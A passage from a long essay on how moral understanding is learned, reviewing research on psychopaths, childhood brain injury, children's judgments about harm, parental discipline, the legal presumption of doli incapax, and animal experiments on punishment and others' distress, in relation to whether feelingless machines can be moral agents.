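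The new task also had a weakness, since a prisoner could do well on it by knowing what other people think. An atheist who went to a Catholic school may likewise be able to sort sins into mortal and venial without believing in sin. The study therefore gives good evidence that psychopathic offenders know which acts other people judge morally wrong, but much weaker evidence that they make those judgments themselves.

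Research on other kinds of moral judgment has also found smaller differences than the popular image of the psychopath suggests. In 2018 Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld combined studies with more than 4,000 participants and found small correlations, between about 0.1 and 0.2, between psychopathy scores and moral judgment. An earlier meta-analysis by Dawel and colleagues (2012) found that people with psychopathy are worse at recognizing emotions in faces and voices. The difficulty extended beyond fear and sadness, the emotions one might expect to be affected if only a response to distress were missing.

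Psychopaths respond less to others' distress than most people do. In 1997 Blair and his colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners sweated less than other prisoners when shown pictures of people in distress, whereas threatening pictures affected both groups about equally. Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed psychopathic offenders films of hands touching, hurting or rejecting each other. At first the offenders' brains reacted less than other people's did, but much of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt.

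Psychopaths are therefore a poor model for a machine that feels nothing. They can suffer, and many can apparently share another's feelings when they try. Véliz accepts that they have experiences, and replies that the ability to feel is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. Because psychopaths can feel, the prisoners who did well on the sorting task don't refute her argument, but for the same reason, psychopaths who fail to understand morality aren't evidence that a being without any feelings would fail too.

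### Damage in infancy and damage in adulthood

Neurologists had long known that injuries to the lower, middle part of the frontal lobes can ruin a person's conduct while leaving intelligence intact. One much-studied patient had a tumour removed from this area at 35. He went on to lose his job, his savings and his marriage, but he still knew what people ought to do, and when researchers asked him about moral dilemmas he reasoned as well as other adults.

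Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two people who were injured much earlier in life. A car ran over one of them when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes with siblings who turned out well. When the girl was three, her parents noticed that neither scolding nor physical punishment had much effect on her. Later she stole from her family, lied constantly, showed no remorse and neglected her baby. The boy also grew up to steal and lie without apparent guilt.

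Both scored normally on most intelligence tests. But unlike the patient injured as an adult, they reasoned about moral dilemmas much as young children do. In one standard dilemma, a man could save his dying wife by stealing a drug, and they mainly considered whether he would get into trouble.

This contrast suggests that the damaged area matters more for acquiring moral understanding than for keeping it. *Arrested development* (2014), by Taber-Thomas and colleagues, supports this by reporting that eight people who had suffered such damage in childhood or adolescence were more willing than others to approve of harming someone for selfish reasons. People injured as adults generally reject such acts, though Koenigs and colleagues (2007) found them unusually willing to sacrifice one person to save several, for instance by pushing a man in front of a trolley.

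These cases are the best evidence that people need emotion to learn right from wrong, but they don't isolate sympathy. The two patients Anderson studied also had trouble learning from other kinds of punishment. In a card game played for money, they kept choosing packs that lost in the long run, and their skin showed none of the usual signs of nervousness before they chose. A child who can't learn from any bad outcome won't learn from a scolding or from her brother's tears. Two patients are also a very small sample, although researchers examined them carefully.

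Even if children need sympathy to learn that harm is wrong, machines might learn it in some other way. A language model can learn that hitting hurts without hitting anyone, because it is trained on an enormous amount of writing by people who have been hit, or who have hit someone and regretted it. Evidence from brain injuries can't settle whether the model learns anything more than the pattern of those people's judgments.

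### Knowing without caring

If some psychopaths classify acts correctly but don't care, moral knowledge may not require feeling. A man can know that smoking is bad for him and smoke anyway, and perhaps a psychopath knows in the same way that robbery is wrong. On this reading, the psychopath is a good candidate for blame because he knew better. A machine might also know that lying is wrong without feeling anything, but its developers could not assume that it would tell the truth.

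The alternative is that the psychopath lacks full moral knowledge. He knows that people call robbery wrong, as an atheist knows which sins are mortal, but he doesn't think it is wrong. Philosophers called motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is at least slightly motivated not to do it. If they are right, it is doubtful whether we should hold the psychopath fully responsible. Véliz cites the philosopher Neil Levy, who thinks we shouldn't. On this reading, no score on a test of moral judgment could prove that a machine knows right from wrong. We would also need to find out whether its judgments affect what it does.

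Internalism connects moral judgment with motivation, which need not involve feeling. Someone numbed by severe depression may feel nothing when she sees a dog being kicked, yet still step in because she knows that kicking it is wrong. Her case shows that moral knowledge can survive and guide behaviour after feeling has gone. It doesn't show that a being could learn morality without feeling, because she had feelings earlier in life. Psychopaths who know that harm is wrong and don't care are a problem for the view that knowing requires caring, but they don't show whether caring requires feeling.

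Caring isn't part of the definition of moral understanding either. A psychopath who could explain that a new kind of fraud is wrong because of what it does to its victims would have moral understanding. The patients in Blair's study mentioned victims less often than others did, which is some reason to doubt that their understanding was complete. Researchers can test this by asking people for explanations instead of having them sort acts into two categories.

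### The functionalist reply

Functionalists think moral agency depends on how a being behaves and responds, regardless of its inner experience. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, contrast this with the standard view, which the philosopher Deborah Johnson defends. Johnson requires an agent's behaviour to come from its own beliefs, desires and other mental states. Floridi and Sanders require only that a system interact with its surroundings, be able to change its state without an immediate outside cause, and adapt how it changes state based on the results. A thermostat that learned its owner's habits might meet these conditions, so meeting them is little evidence that a system understands anything.

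A better functionalist argument starts from the fact that nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. A woman concludes that her neighbour is sorry from what he says and does, and if a machine behaved the same way, it would seem arbitrary to treat it differently. *Moral encounters of the artificial kind* uses this problem of other minds to argue that moral agency can't depend on inner states. Sparrow answers that people normally see remorse in someone's face rather than infer it from evidence, and that no output from a machine could remove the doubt about whether remorse lies behind it.

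Language models make the functionalist argument harder to use. A neighbour's tears are evidence of sorrow partly because he didn't learn to cry by studying descriptions of sorrow. A model has learned from millions of such descriptions, so it could write a moving apology whether or not it felt anything. Kristin Andrews and the philosopher Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. Models may still have feelings, but what they say about feelings is poor evidence either way.

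Other recent work on language models questions whether caring requires feeling. On some leading theories, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about. *AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argues that on these theories language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and the ability to make and carry out plans, can have desires even if they have no experiences. If so, a machine could care about something without feeling anything, and Véliz's third premise would be false. She could object that a chess program is disposed to win, yet nobody supposes winning matters to it. A defender of machine caring would need to point to more than a disposition to act, for example a concern for people that the machine applied to unfamiliar situations and kept to even when it hindered its other goals.

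### What role a machine should have

Behdadi and Munthe think this debate has become too confused to help anyone decide what to do with a machine, because its participants mean different things by "moral agent". They propose asking how far people should include machines in practices such as assigning responsibility, instead of asking whether machines meet the conditions for moral agency. People might share responsibility with a machine, treat it like a trained dog, or extend its responsibilities gradually as they do with a growing child.

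The proposal faces what Behdadi and Munthe call the demarcation problem. A criterion strict enough to keep machines out of a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, while one loose enough to include everyone may let in machines that don't belong. A test of remorse, for instance, might exclude psychopaths, whom courts usually hold responsible.

Véliz is not satisfied with setting aside the question of moral agency, because if machines aren't moral agents, somebody else must answer for what they do. But this is a practical concern of the sort Behdadi and Munthe want to discuss. She fears that companies will avoid responsibility by blaming their algorithms, and she thinks that locking up a robot that values nothing would be only for show. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that blaming a robot could still have a point. Military robots are bound to make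 mistakes, so their builders have a reason to make them respond properly to blame. That would be a reason to correct the robot, and the company that built it could remain fully responsible.

Feeling matters more in some roles than in others. A hospital that used a model to notice bruises suggesting someone is beating a child would need the model to be accurate but would not need it to feel upset. If the hospital sent the child home by mistake, however, an apology from the model would be worth very little, because an apology has to come from someone who can be sorry.

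Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to compare moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice on the same dilemmas from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. On average, participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. Sparrow could fairly reply that they were judging words and didn't have to live with the decision. But readers of the column are in much the same position, and they can learn from Appiah why an act would be wrong without knowing anything about his life. If a model gives them the same explanation, they can learn it from the model too, even if the model has never cared about anyone.

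## What people learn from punishment and from explanation

When a toddler hits her brother, he cries, and her mother takes hold of her arm and tells her that hitting hurts people. Any of these might teach her that hitting is wrong, but they usually happen together, so psychologists can't easily tell from watching families which one teaches this. They have also asked children about schools with strange rules, and run experiments in which an adult controls what the child sees and hears.

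### What young children say about hitting

A child who had learned only from punishment that hitting was wrong ought to think it would be all right if a teacher allowed it. The American psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues began testing this in the 1970s. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) describes the usual method. A researcher tells the child about someone who breaks a rule, then asks the questions that Blair later put to psychopathic patients, including whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. The researcher also asks whether the act would be wrong everywhere.

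In 1981 Judith Smetana asked 44 children aged from about two and a half to nearly five questions like these about pictures of ordinary preschool misdeeds. The children thought that acts like shoving another child were more serious and deserved more punishment than acts like not sitting on the rug at story time. They also more often said that acts like shoving would be wrong even if the school had no rule against them. In 1990 Smetana and Braeges looked for the beginnings of this distinction in toddlers. According to *Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction* (2011), the toddlers were more likely to think that hitting would also be wrong in other places than that failing to put toys away would be, but they drew no other distinction. By about three and a half, children also thought that hitting was more serious and that its wrongness depended less on a rule.

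Weston and Turiel (1980) described imaginary schools to children aged about five to eleven. One school let children hit each other, and another let them take their clothes off. A five-year-old boy said it was not okay for a school to allow hitting, because it hurts people and makes them unhappy. He did not object to the undressing, because the head of the school was the boss. BOLD's *Young children don't blindly adopt adult norms* reports that preschool children also say the rule against hitting applies in other countries.

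Turiel thinks children learn the difference between moral and conventional rules largely from what they see. MoralEdK12's *Social Domain Theory* explains that hitting harms someone whatever the rules are, whereas "professor" is a better form of address only if people have adopted it. Nucci and Turiel (1976) observed 98 incidents in four preschools in which someone broke a moral or conventional rule. They concluded that a very young child could learn directly from the victim's response that an act was unjust.

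The children's answers are strong evidence that they don't think "wrong" means "punished", but weaker evidence that they learned the difference by seeing harm. The mothers Dahl observed were firmer about hitting than about spills, and less willing to give in. A child could have learned the difference from noticing which rules her mother never relaxed and hearing her say that hitting hurts, without paying much attention to her brother crying.

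### Harms outside the playground

Nearly all the harmful acts in this research were ones that small children know, such as pulling hair or pushing someone off a swing. Kelly and colleagues point out that researchers used such examples even with imprisoned murderers. In their own online survey, they asked 1,635 adults about a wider range of harms. Each person read two versions of one story and said whether what happened was OK. In six of the nine pairs of stories, the rules allowed an act in one version and forbade it in the other. In one such pair, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children, either with her principal's permission or against the law and her principal's orders.

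| Act | Said it was OK when allowed | Said it was OK when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in a mock interrogation | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

If participants judged all harmful acts wrong whatever the authorities said, the two columns should be about the same. Many participants also thought it was acceptable to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. Kelly and colleagues conclude that people don't reliably treat rules against harm as independent of authority, and that the questions may not detect an important psychological distinction. This would cast doubt on what Blair inferred from his patients' answers.

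Earlier studies had found the opposite mismatch, in which people treat harmless acts as moral wrongs. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues found that poorer people in Brazil and the United States thought it seriously wrong to clean a toilet with the national flag, even in private. Children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave similar answers about calling a teacher by his first name.

However, the survey is weaker evidence against Turiel than it looks. In four of the six pairs, most people still objected when the rules allowed the act. Permission can also change what an act does to someone. A commando who joins a unit knowing that it stages brutal interrogations has arguably agreed to them, and a sergeant who stages one against orders is also being disobedient. So a person could judge the two versions differently without thinking that an order can make cruelty right. This explanation doesn't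 work as well for the spanked boy, who didn't agree to be spanked. Which version people read first also affected their answers in most of the pairs, and Kelly and colleagues say they don't know how to interpret this.

Children's answers about hitting are good evidence of what they think about hitting, but what they learn about one kind of harm doesn't automatically extend to others, especially those their society allows. A girl who understands that nobody could make it right to hit her brother may grow up to think that a principal can make it right to spank a student.

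### Whether babies prefer helpers

Some psychologists think people may be able to judge others' behaviour before anyone has punished or taught them. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) seemed to find evidence of this in babies. They showed babies a wooden character with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies could reach for either the helper or the hinderer, nearly all of them chose the helper, even at six months.

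Other laboratories had mixed success in repeating the result, so 37 of them, on five continents, ran the same experiment together. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that they tested 1,018 babies and could include 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, in the analysis. Of the babies who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper, as expected if they had chosen at random. Other babies saw the characters push an object that wasn't alive, and 55.85% of them chose the one that pushed it up, which didn't differ significantly from chance either.

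The replication is much better evidence than the original hill experiment, which tested only a few dozen babies. Babies may still prefer helpers in other situations. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that slightly older babies looked more at a helper in a different scene involving a ball. The researchers suggest that where a baby looks may be a more sensitive measure than what it reaches for. But even a reliable preference for helpers might not be a moral one. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* explores the possibility that babies take help as a sign that one character cares about another, which is useful for a baby to know whether or not helping is good.

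Railton's argument that babies judge acts in context relied on similar puppet experiments, so that part of his case is now less secure. His main claim, that children learn about harm by building a picture of the people around them, doesn't require them to be born with a preference for helpers.

### Explaining harm and asserting power

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman compared the ways parents respond when a child hurts someone. Some use what he called power assertion, which includes smacking, threatening and taking away toys. Others withdraw affection, for example by refusing to speak to the child. A third method, which he called induction, is to point out what the child has done to somebody else: "He's crying because you pushed him."

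Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein studied American children of about 12 or 13 in 1967. Among middle-class children, those whose mothers often explained the effects of their acts tended to show more guilt and other signs of having made moral standards their own. Those whose mothers relied on their power over the child tended to show fewer of these signs. Withdrawing affection made little difference. Among working-class children, the researchers found hardly any of these connections.

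Hoffman explained the pattern by what a child pays attention to when she is in trouble. A little pressure from a parent makes her stop and listen, but too much makes her frightened or angry, and then she thinks about herself. If the parent directs her attention to the victim, she may feel sympathy for him, and guilt once she sees that she caused his distress. Hoffman thought she would later remember the lesson, for example that pushing hurts people, but forget who had taught it to her, so the idea would come to feel like her own.

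In *Spare the Rod, the Time-Out, and Every Other Kind of Childhood Punishment*, the philosopher Ryder (2017) argues that children who have done wrong should feel guilt and sympathy for the victim. A boy whose father has banned him from watching his favourite programme is mostly upset about missing the programme. Ryder therefore thinks that punishment tends to get in the way of the feelings it is meant to produce, and that parents should give it up altogether.

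Research comparing families can't establish much about cause, because a mother may explain more to a child who already listens. Parents and children also share genes, so a calm mother may have a calm child whatever she says to him. Choe, Olson and Sameroff (2013) partly addressed these problems by following 241 children from the age of three to ten. Three-year-olds whose teachers reported more behaviour problems received more physical punishment from their mothers at five and a half, which suggests that the children's behaviour was partly causing the punishment. But mothers who explained more when their children were three had children with fewer problems at five and a half. Hoffman would predict this, though the study measured behaviour, and a well-behaved child may not understand why hitting is wrong.

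In an influential 1994 review, Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued that no method of discipline works best for every child and every misdeed. The child has to understand what the parent means and then accept it. An explanation fails if it is too complicated for the child to understand or if the child thinks it is unfair. A punishment can sometimes help by showing that the parent is serious.

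Experiments can better isolate the effect of an explanation, because the researcher decides which children get one. Ross Parke (1969) sounded a buzzer whenever boys of about six to eight touched some attractive toys, and then left them alone with the toys. Among boys who were given no reason for the rule, those who had heard a loud buzzer touched the toys less than those who had heard a quiet one. Boys who were told that the toys might break and that he had no others touched them less than boys given no reason, and the loudness made much less difference.

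In an experiment by Jonathan Freedman (1965), boys heard that it was wrong to play with a toy robot. Some also heard that the experimenter would be very angry and would do something about it if they did. Almost no one in either group played with the robot while the experimenter was out of the room. Weeks later, another adult let the boys play with whatever they liked. Most of those who had heard the threat chose the robot, compared with about a third of the others. Boys who had resisted without a serious threat seem to have concluded that they didn't want the robot or shouldn't play with it, though playing with it wasn't actually wrong and nobody had explained why it would be.

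### Punishment as a message

Punishment can also be a way of communicating with a child, although Hoffman's categories make punishing and explaining look like alternatives. Mark Ho and colleagues (2019) investigated whether people use rewards and punishments to communicate or only to condition behavior. In their experiments, people trained a cartoon dog to follow a path to a door without walking on the flowers. They could reward or punish the dog after each step.

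Someone conditioning the dog has to make sure it can't earn rewards by going round in circles. Suppose a trainer takes away 1 point when the dog steps onto the flowers and gives it 2 when it steps back onto the path. The dog gains 1 point each time it does both, so if it cared only about points, it would keep stepping on and off the flowers and never reach the door. Participants often gave feedback with this flaw. Their feedback makes sense if they meant the reward for stepping back as "yes, that's the right way", because a learner who understood this would carry on to the door. People tended to keep teaching this way even when the researchers had programmed the dog to collect rewards and it learned to go round in circles.

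These experiments were about how people teach, not how children learn. But if parents punish in order to communicate, a child who asks herself what her mother means can learn more from a scolding than that it is unpleasant. She might realize that her mother was worried about her brother when she hit him, but about the carpet when she spilled her milk. Hampton's theory of punishment lacked an account of how the penalty itself can teach, and this supplies part of one. A child can also misread the scolding. If her mother is usually bad-tempered in the evening, she may conclude only that she shouldn't hit people in the evening.

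A child who understands her mother's message may still learn only that her mother wants her to stop hitting. To learn that hitting is wrong, she also has to see that her mother has a good reason for wanting this.

### Working out a rule from a few examples

Nobody punishes a child for every possible way of hurting someone, so she has to work out how far a rule extends. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues in *Rational Rules* (2021) that people do this by a kind of statistical reasoning, and that they can learn subtle moral rules this way from little evidence.

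For example, a girl might be choosing between two rules. The narrow rule forbids four kinds of act: hitting, kicking, biting and pushing. The wide rule forbids these and also forbids standing by while a friend does any of them, which makes eight. She sees adults object to three violations, and all three are cases of a child hurting someone himself. If adults pick their examples at random from everything their rule forbids, the chance that all three fall at particular places in the list is:

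narrow rule: (1/4)³ = 1/64

wide rule: (1/8)³ = 1/512

So the examples are eight times as likely if the narrow rule is right, because if adults also objected to standing by, it would be a surprising coincidence that they had never mentioned it. If she had started out thinking the wide rule was twice as likely, she would now favour the narrow one by four to one. A single scolding for standing by would rule out the narrow rule.

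Nichols and his colleagues taught made-up rules to adults by giving them examples of violations, and found that they generalized in much this way. This could explain why many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. Cushman traces such judgments to aversions people attach to acts, whereas Nichols thinks people may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from the examples they met.

But the calculation depends on how the learner thinks the examples came about. The dog's owner punished it for twenty thefts, all in her presence. "Do not take meat while watched" covers half as many kinds of situation as "do not take meat", so by the same arithmetic the twenty punishments favour the first rule by 2²⁰ to 1, which is more than a million to one. The dog would be reasoning well but would reach the wrong conclusion, because it would be treating the punishments as a random sample of what the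 rule forbids, when an owner can punish only the thefts she finds out about. To see that the punishments fit both rules equally well, a learner needs to know this about the owner as well as count the punishments.

Statistical reasoning also doesn't explain why an act is wrong, since a child could learn how widely a rule about napkins applies in the same way. Nichols and Alisabeth Ayars have argued that people treat wide agreement as evidence that a moral claim is true for everyone, which might help explain why children think hitting is wrong in other countries. It is reasonable to treat agreement as some evidence, but someone who relied on it alone in Woolman's New Jersey would have concluded that slavery was permissible. To learn that it was wrong, Woolman had to consider what it did to the people enslaved.

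### When an incentive changes the meaning of an act

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks, and published the results in 2000 as *A Fine Is a Price*. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind with their children. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels, then about three dollars, for each child they collected more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, late collections at these centres roughly doubled. There was no similar rise at the other four.

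Parents came late more often after the centres introduced the fine, whereas a theory that considers only how unpleasant a penalty is would predict that lateness would fall, or at least not rise. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt they were taking advantage of the teacher's generosity, and now felt they were buying a service. Dropping the fine at the start of the seventeenth week didn't restore the old sense of obligation, and parents kept coming late about as often as they had while it was in force.

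The researchers counted late parents but didn't ask them what they thought, so another explanation is possible. Before the fine, parents may have worried that the centre would do something drastic if they were late too often. They learned from the three-dollar fine that it wouldn't, and they still knew this after the fine was removed. Either way, parents learned something from the fine other than that lateness was wrong. A fine of 500 shekels would presumably have made them punctual, but it might not have made them more considerate.

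Rewards can have a similar effect on very young children. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) gave 20-month-olds several chances to pick up things that an adult had dropped and couldn't reach. Each time they helped, some children got a cube that worked an exciting toy, some got praise, and some got nothing. The adult then kept dropping things but stopped giving rewards. The children who had received nothing helped in 89% of these later trials, those who had received praise in 81%, and those who had received cubes in only 53%.

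Warneken and Tomasello concluded that toddlers already want to help, and that the cubes had weakened this motive. The children may have come to see helping as a way of getting cubes, or they may just have been disappointed when the cubes stopped. Rats used to a large reward run more slowly for a small one than rats that have never had anything better, and this needn't mean that they see running differently. The study also had only about a dozen children in each group. It better supports a more modest conclusion, that a toddler may help without any reward and that adding one can make her less helpful later.

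### Naughty or seriously wrong

Criminal courts sometimes have to decide whether a child knew that a particular act was wrong. Under English common law, a child under seven could not commit a crime. The law presumed that a child between seven and fourteen couldn't either, unless the prosecution proved otherwise. Lawyers call this presumption *doli incapax*, Latin for "incapable of crime". The House of Lords (2009) quoted an older justification for the presumption, that children lack the discretion "to discern between good and evil". It also quoted a judge who told a jury in 1918 that it could convict a boy only if he had known that his act was "gravely wrong, seriously wrong".

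England and Wales abolished the presumption in 1998, so courts there can convict a ten-year-old without this extra proof. The Justice Gap's *Ministers to look at age of criminal responsibility* reports that a 2026 government white paper reopened the debate about whether ten is too young. Australia kept the presumption, and the leading case there is the High Court's *RP v The Queen* (2016). RP was about eleven and a half when he committed two serious sexual offences against his younger brother. In the first, he used force, saw that his brother was distressed, stopped when an adult came home, and told his brother to say nothing. The trial judge thought this proved that RP knew he was doing something seriously wrong.

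All five High Court judges disagreed and acquitted RP. The prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knew the act was seriously wrong morally, not merely naughty or against the law. There was no evidence about his progress at school or his upbringing, although later tests suggested that his intelligence was very low, and a psychologist thought he might have been abused. One judge, Stephen Gageler, accepted that RP understood he would be punished if caught, but doubted whether he knew the act was seriously wrong by normal adult standards.

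The other four judges said that a court can't assume an eleven-year-old understands that hurting and distressing a younger brother is seriously wrong. In Smetana's research, three-year-olds condemned hitting, but they were asked about familiar acts, and only whether those acts were wrong, which is less than the law requires. The judges also said that children understand an act's seriousness more easily when it concerns something they have experienced. A child who owns things can see why theft is wrong sooner than why fraud or fare evasion is.

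In the 1950s, the legal scholar Glanville Williams pointed out that under the law, the worse a child's moral education has been, the harder it is to convict him. This is a paradox only to someone who thinks the child deserves punishment anyway, or that punishment would give him the education he missed.

*Review of the operation of doli incapax in NSW* (Bellew and Loy, 2025) lists the evidence that New South Wales courts use to decide whether a child knew an act was seriously wrong, including police interviews, school records, psychologists' reports and statements from parents and teachers. Evidence that a child lied or ran away may not be enough, because he may only think that he has been naughty. Even telling the police that he knew the act was seriously wrong may not be enough, because he may mean that he expected to get into trouble.

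After the High Court's decision, the share of cases against children aged 10 to 13 in which the court found the offence proved fell from 76% in 2015–16 to 16% in 2022–23. Over the same period, the share in which prosecutors withdrew every charge rose from 12% to 53%. These figures show that prosecutors could seldom prove, or didn't expect to prove, that the children knew they were doing wrong, but not how many of the children knew.

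Other places use different tests. In Queensland the prosecution need only prove that the child had the capacity to know that he ought not to do the act, even if he did not know it. The police in New South Wales wanted to adopt this test, but Bellew and Loy advised against it. Turkish courts ask whether a child of 12 to 14 could understand the legal meaning and consequences of the act and control his behaviour. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye* (2026) criticizes a law, in force since August 2026, under which children of this age who meet the test can be imprisoned for up to 27 years. A child could know that the law forbids an act and what the penalty is without seeing anything wrong with the act.

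New South Wales wrote its own presumption into legislation that took effect on 1 March 2026. According to the Law Society of NSW's *Youth justice reforms* (2026), the prosecution must still prove that the child knew the act was seriously wrong in a moral sense, and a court can't infer this merely from the fact that he did it. The court must consider his upbringing and his moral and intellectual development, if it knows about them. But it may also decide from what he did and the surrounding circumstances that he knew, without other evidence or despite it. The NSW Bar Association (2025) objected that the bill would weaken an important protection for children and did not codify the common law, although the government claimed it did.

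The new section gives planning the act, including taking steps to avoid detection, as an example of a relevant circumstance. Such planning is some evidence that the child knew the act was seriously wrong, since people often hide what they are ashamed of. But we would expect the same from a child who had learned only that adults would punish him, and dogs, too, have taken more forbidden food when nobody was watching. To find out whether a child had learned that the act was wrong or only that he would be punished for it, a court will usually need to ask what anyone had taught him about the people he might hurt.

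## What animals learn from punishment and from the distress of others

Researchers can't ask a dog or a rat why it did something, as a court can ask a child. They have to set up situations in which an animal that has learned only to expect punishment would behave differently from one that has learned something more.

### What a penalty teaches

Rats quickly learn which act brings a penalty. In an experiment from *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning causes enduring punishment insensitivity*, rats could press two levers for food, but every tenth press on one also gave them a shock. They pressed that lever less. When the researchers offered both levers together and turned off the shocks, the rats still strongly preferred the safe one, as would a program that stores a value for each lever.

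The same shock can deter an animal from eating or prompt it to eat, depending on what comes before and after it. Solomon describes experiments on cats that had learned to eat from a cup. If a cat gets a shock while it is eating, it backs away in fear, and after a few repetitions it may starve itself. But if the shock comes first, as a signal that food is available, a trained cat may start eating within five seconds, and its appetite doesn't seem to suffer.

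Solomon also notes that a punishment works less well the longer it comes after the act. An owner who gets home and scolds the dog for rubbish it scattered that morning is punishing it hours too late. The dog may well learn from this, but it will probably connect the scolding with rubbish on the floor and the owner's return, not with scattering the rubbish.

### The guilty look

Many owners think their dogs know when they have done wrong. When they come home, the dog looks away, crouches, wags its tail low or hides under the bed, even before they have found the rubbish it spilled.

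Alexandra Horowitz tested whether dogs look guilty because they know they have misbehaved in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"* (2009), filming 14 dogs whose owners forbade them to eat a treat and then left the room. The dog ate the treat or the experimenter took it away, and the owner returned and either scolded the dog or greeted it warmly. The dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat. The look was strongest in dogs that were scolded but hadn't eaten it, perhaps because they weren't expecting a scolding.

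Owners could object that the scolding hid a subtler sign of guilt, which they would have seen at the door. *The Guilty Looking Companion*, Julie Hecht's article in Scientific American, describes an experiment that tested this. She and her colleagues in Budapest gave dogs a chance to steal food from a table while their owners were out. When the owners returned, but before they could see whether the food was gone, dogs that had stolen it were no more likely to look guilty than dogs that hadn't. Overall, owners were better than chance at guessing whether their dogs had stolen the food, but they had already seen how their dogs behaved in an earlier trial. The advantage disappeared when the researchers considered only the owners most likely to be judging by the greeting.

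Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced by the dogs' action...*, tested 96 dogs in Croatia. Half of the dogs ate a forbidden piece of food. For the other half, the experimenter removed the food. For half of each group, the experimenter then put food back where the owner had left it, so nothing seemed to be missing. The owners came in, watched their dogs for ten seconds without speaking, and said whether they thought the dog had eaten the food. They said yes for 26 of the 48 dogs that had eaten it and for 26 of the 48 that had not. The presence of food also made no overall difference to the owners' answers.

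The experimenter stayed in the room throughout, which might have made the dogs forget the command. The experimenter also tapped near the food if a dog hesitated, and the dog could have taken this as permission. So the experiment doesn't prove that dogs never feel guilty, but it gives owners little reason to think they can see guilt in a dog's face.

Conditioning can explain why some dogs look guilty before anyone scolds them. In the 1970s, a vet suggested that the owner of Nicki, a dog who shredded paper when she was alone, shred some paper herself, go out and come back. Nicki looked guilty even though she hadn't shredded the paper. She had presumably learned to expect trouble when her owner came home to paper on the floor. Dogs can also learn to cower at a harmless object if it has been in the room whenever their owners came in angry. Nearly 60% of the owners Hecht surveyed said the guilty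 look led them to scold their dogs less. A dog that escapes a scolding by cowering may learn to do it again without knowing what it did wrong.

### Giving up food to spare another animal

A child scolded for hurting another child may learn most from the other child's tears, but punishment experiments leave out the victim's distress. In 1959 Russell Church reported that rats went without food after learning that getting it gave another rat an electric shock. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jules Masserman and colleagues found the same in rhesus monkeys in 1964, and other researchers later found it in pigeons.

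These animals may have been too upset to eat. *The role of the prefrontal cortex in social interactions of animal models* interprets the result of an early experiment of this kind as emotion passing from one rat to another. A rat that freezes whenever its neighbour squeals will press a lever less often, even if it doesn't know that the lever causes the squealing.

One way to deal with this problem is to warn the rat beforehand. In *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events*, rats heard a sound that signalled whether pressing a lever for sugar would also shock another rat. They pressed less often and more slowly when the sound signalled a shock, although no rat had yet been hurt on that trial. But a sound that regularly comes before squealing could become frightening in itself, just as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at the sound of a bell.

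Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, used a better control. A rat could get a sugar pellet from either of two levers, one of which was harder to press. Once the researchers knew which lever the rat preferred, they set that lever to also shock a rat in the next compartment for one second. On average, the 24 rats tested used that lever less over the next three days. Nine of them changed their preference by more than chance would explain, cutting their use of the lever by between a quarter and four-fifths.

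In the control group, the neighbours received the same sequences of shocks as the neighbours of the rats that had switched most. But these shocks came a few seconds after the rat pressing the levers had left the food tray, and didn't depend on which lever it had pressed. None of the rats in this group switched. A neighbour's distress alone therefore wasn't enough to make a rat switch, and the rats that did switch had learned that one of the levers brought on the distress.

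The researchers also varied what it cost to spare the neighbour. When the harmful lever gave two pellets and the harmless one gave a single pellet, rats still shifted towards the harmless one. When the harmful lever gave three, they did not shift significantly. If each pellet is worth 1 and a neighbour's shock costs the rat *c*, the two levers compare as follows:

two pellets: the harmful lever is worth 2 − *c*, so switching pays if *c* is more than 1

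three pellets: the harmful lever is worth 3 − *c*, so switching pays if *c* is more than 2

The average rat thus behaved roughly as if sparing a neighbour a shock were worth between one and two pellets. This estimate is crude, because rats differ and a third pellet may be worth less than the first. But it shows that a reward learner could produce these results without any idea of wrongness, as long as it found the other rat's distress unpleasant. It would weigh the distress against the food, much as the sales program weighed its penalty for lying.

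Most of the rats that switched had each received four shocks before the experiment, which complicates the result. Of the 14 rats in a separate group that had never been shocked, only two switched, and the group as a whole showed no significant change. Perhaps a rat has to feel a shock to understand what its neighbour is going through, which would fit Véliz's claim that understanding pain requires having felt some. Or the squeals may just remind the rat of its own shocks. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues think the rats may have been mainly sparing themselves an unpleasant feeling.

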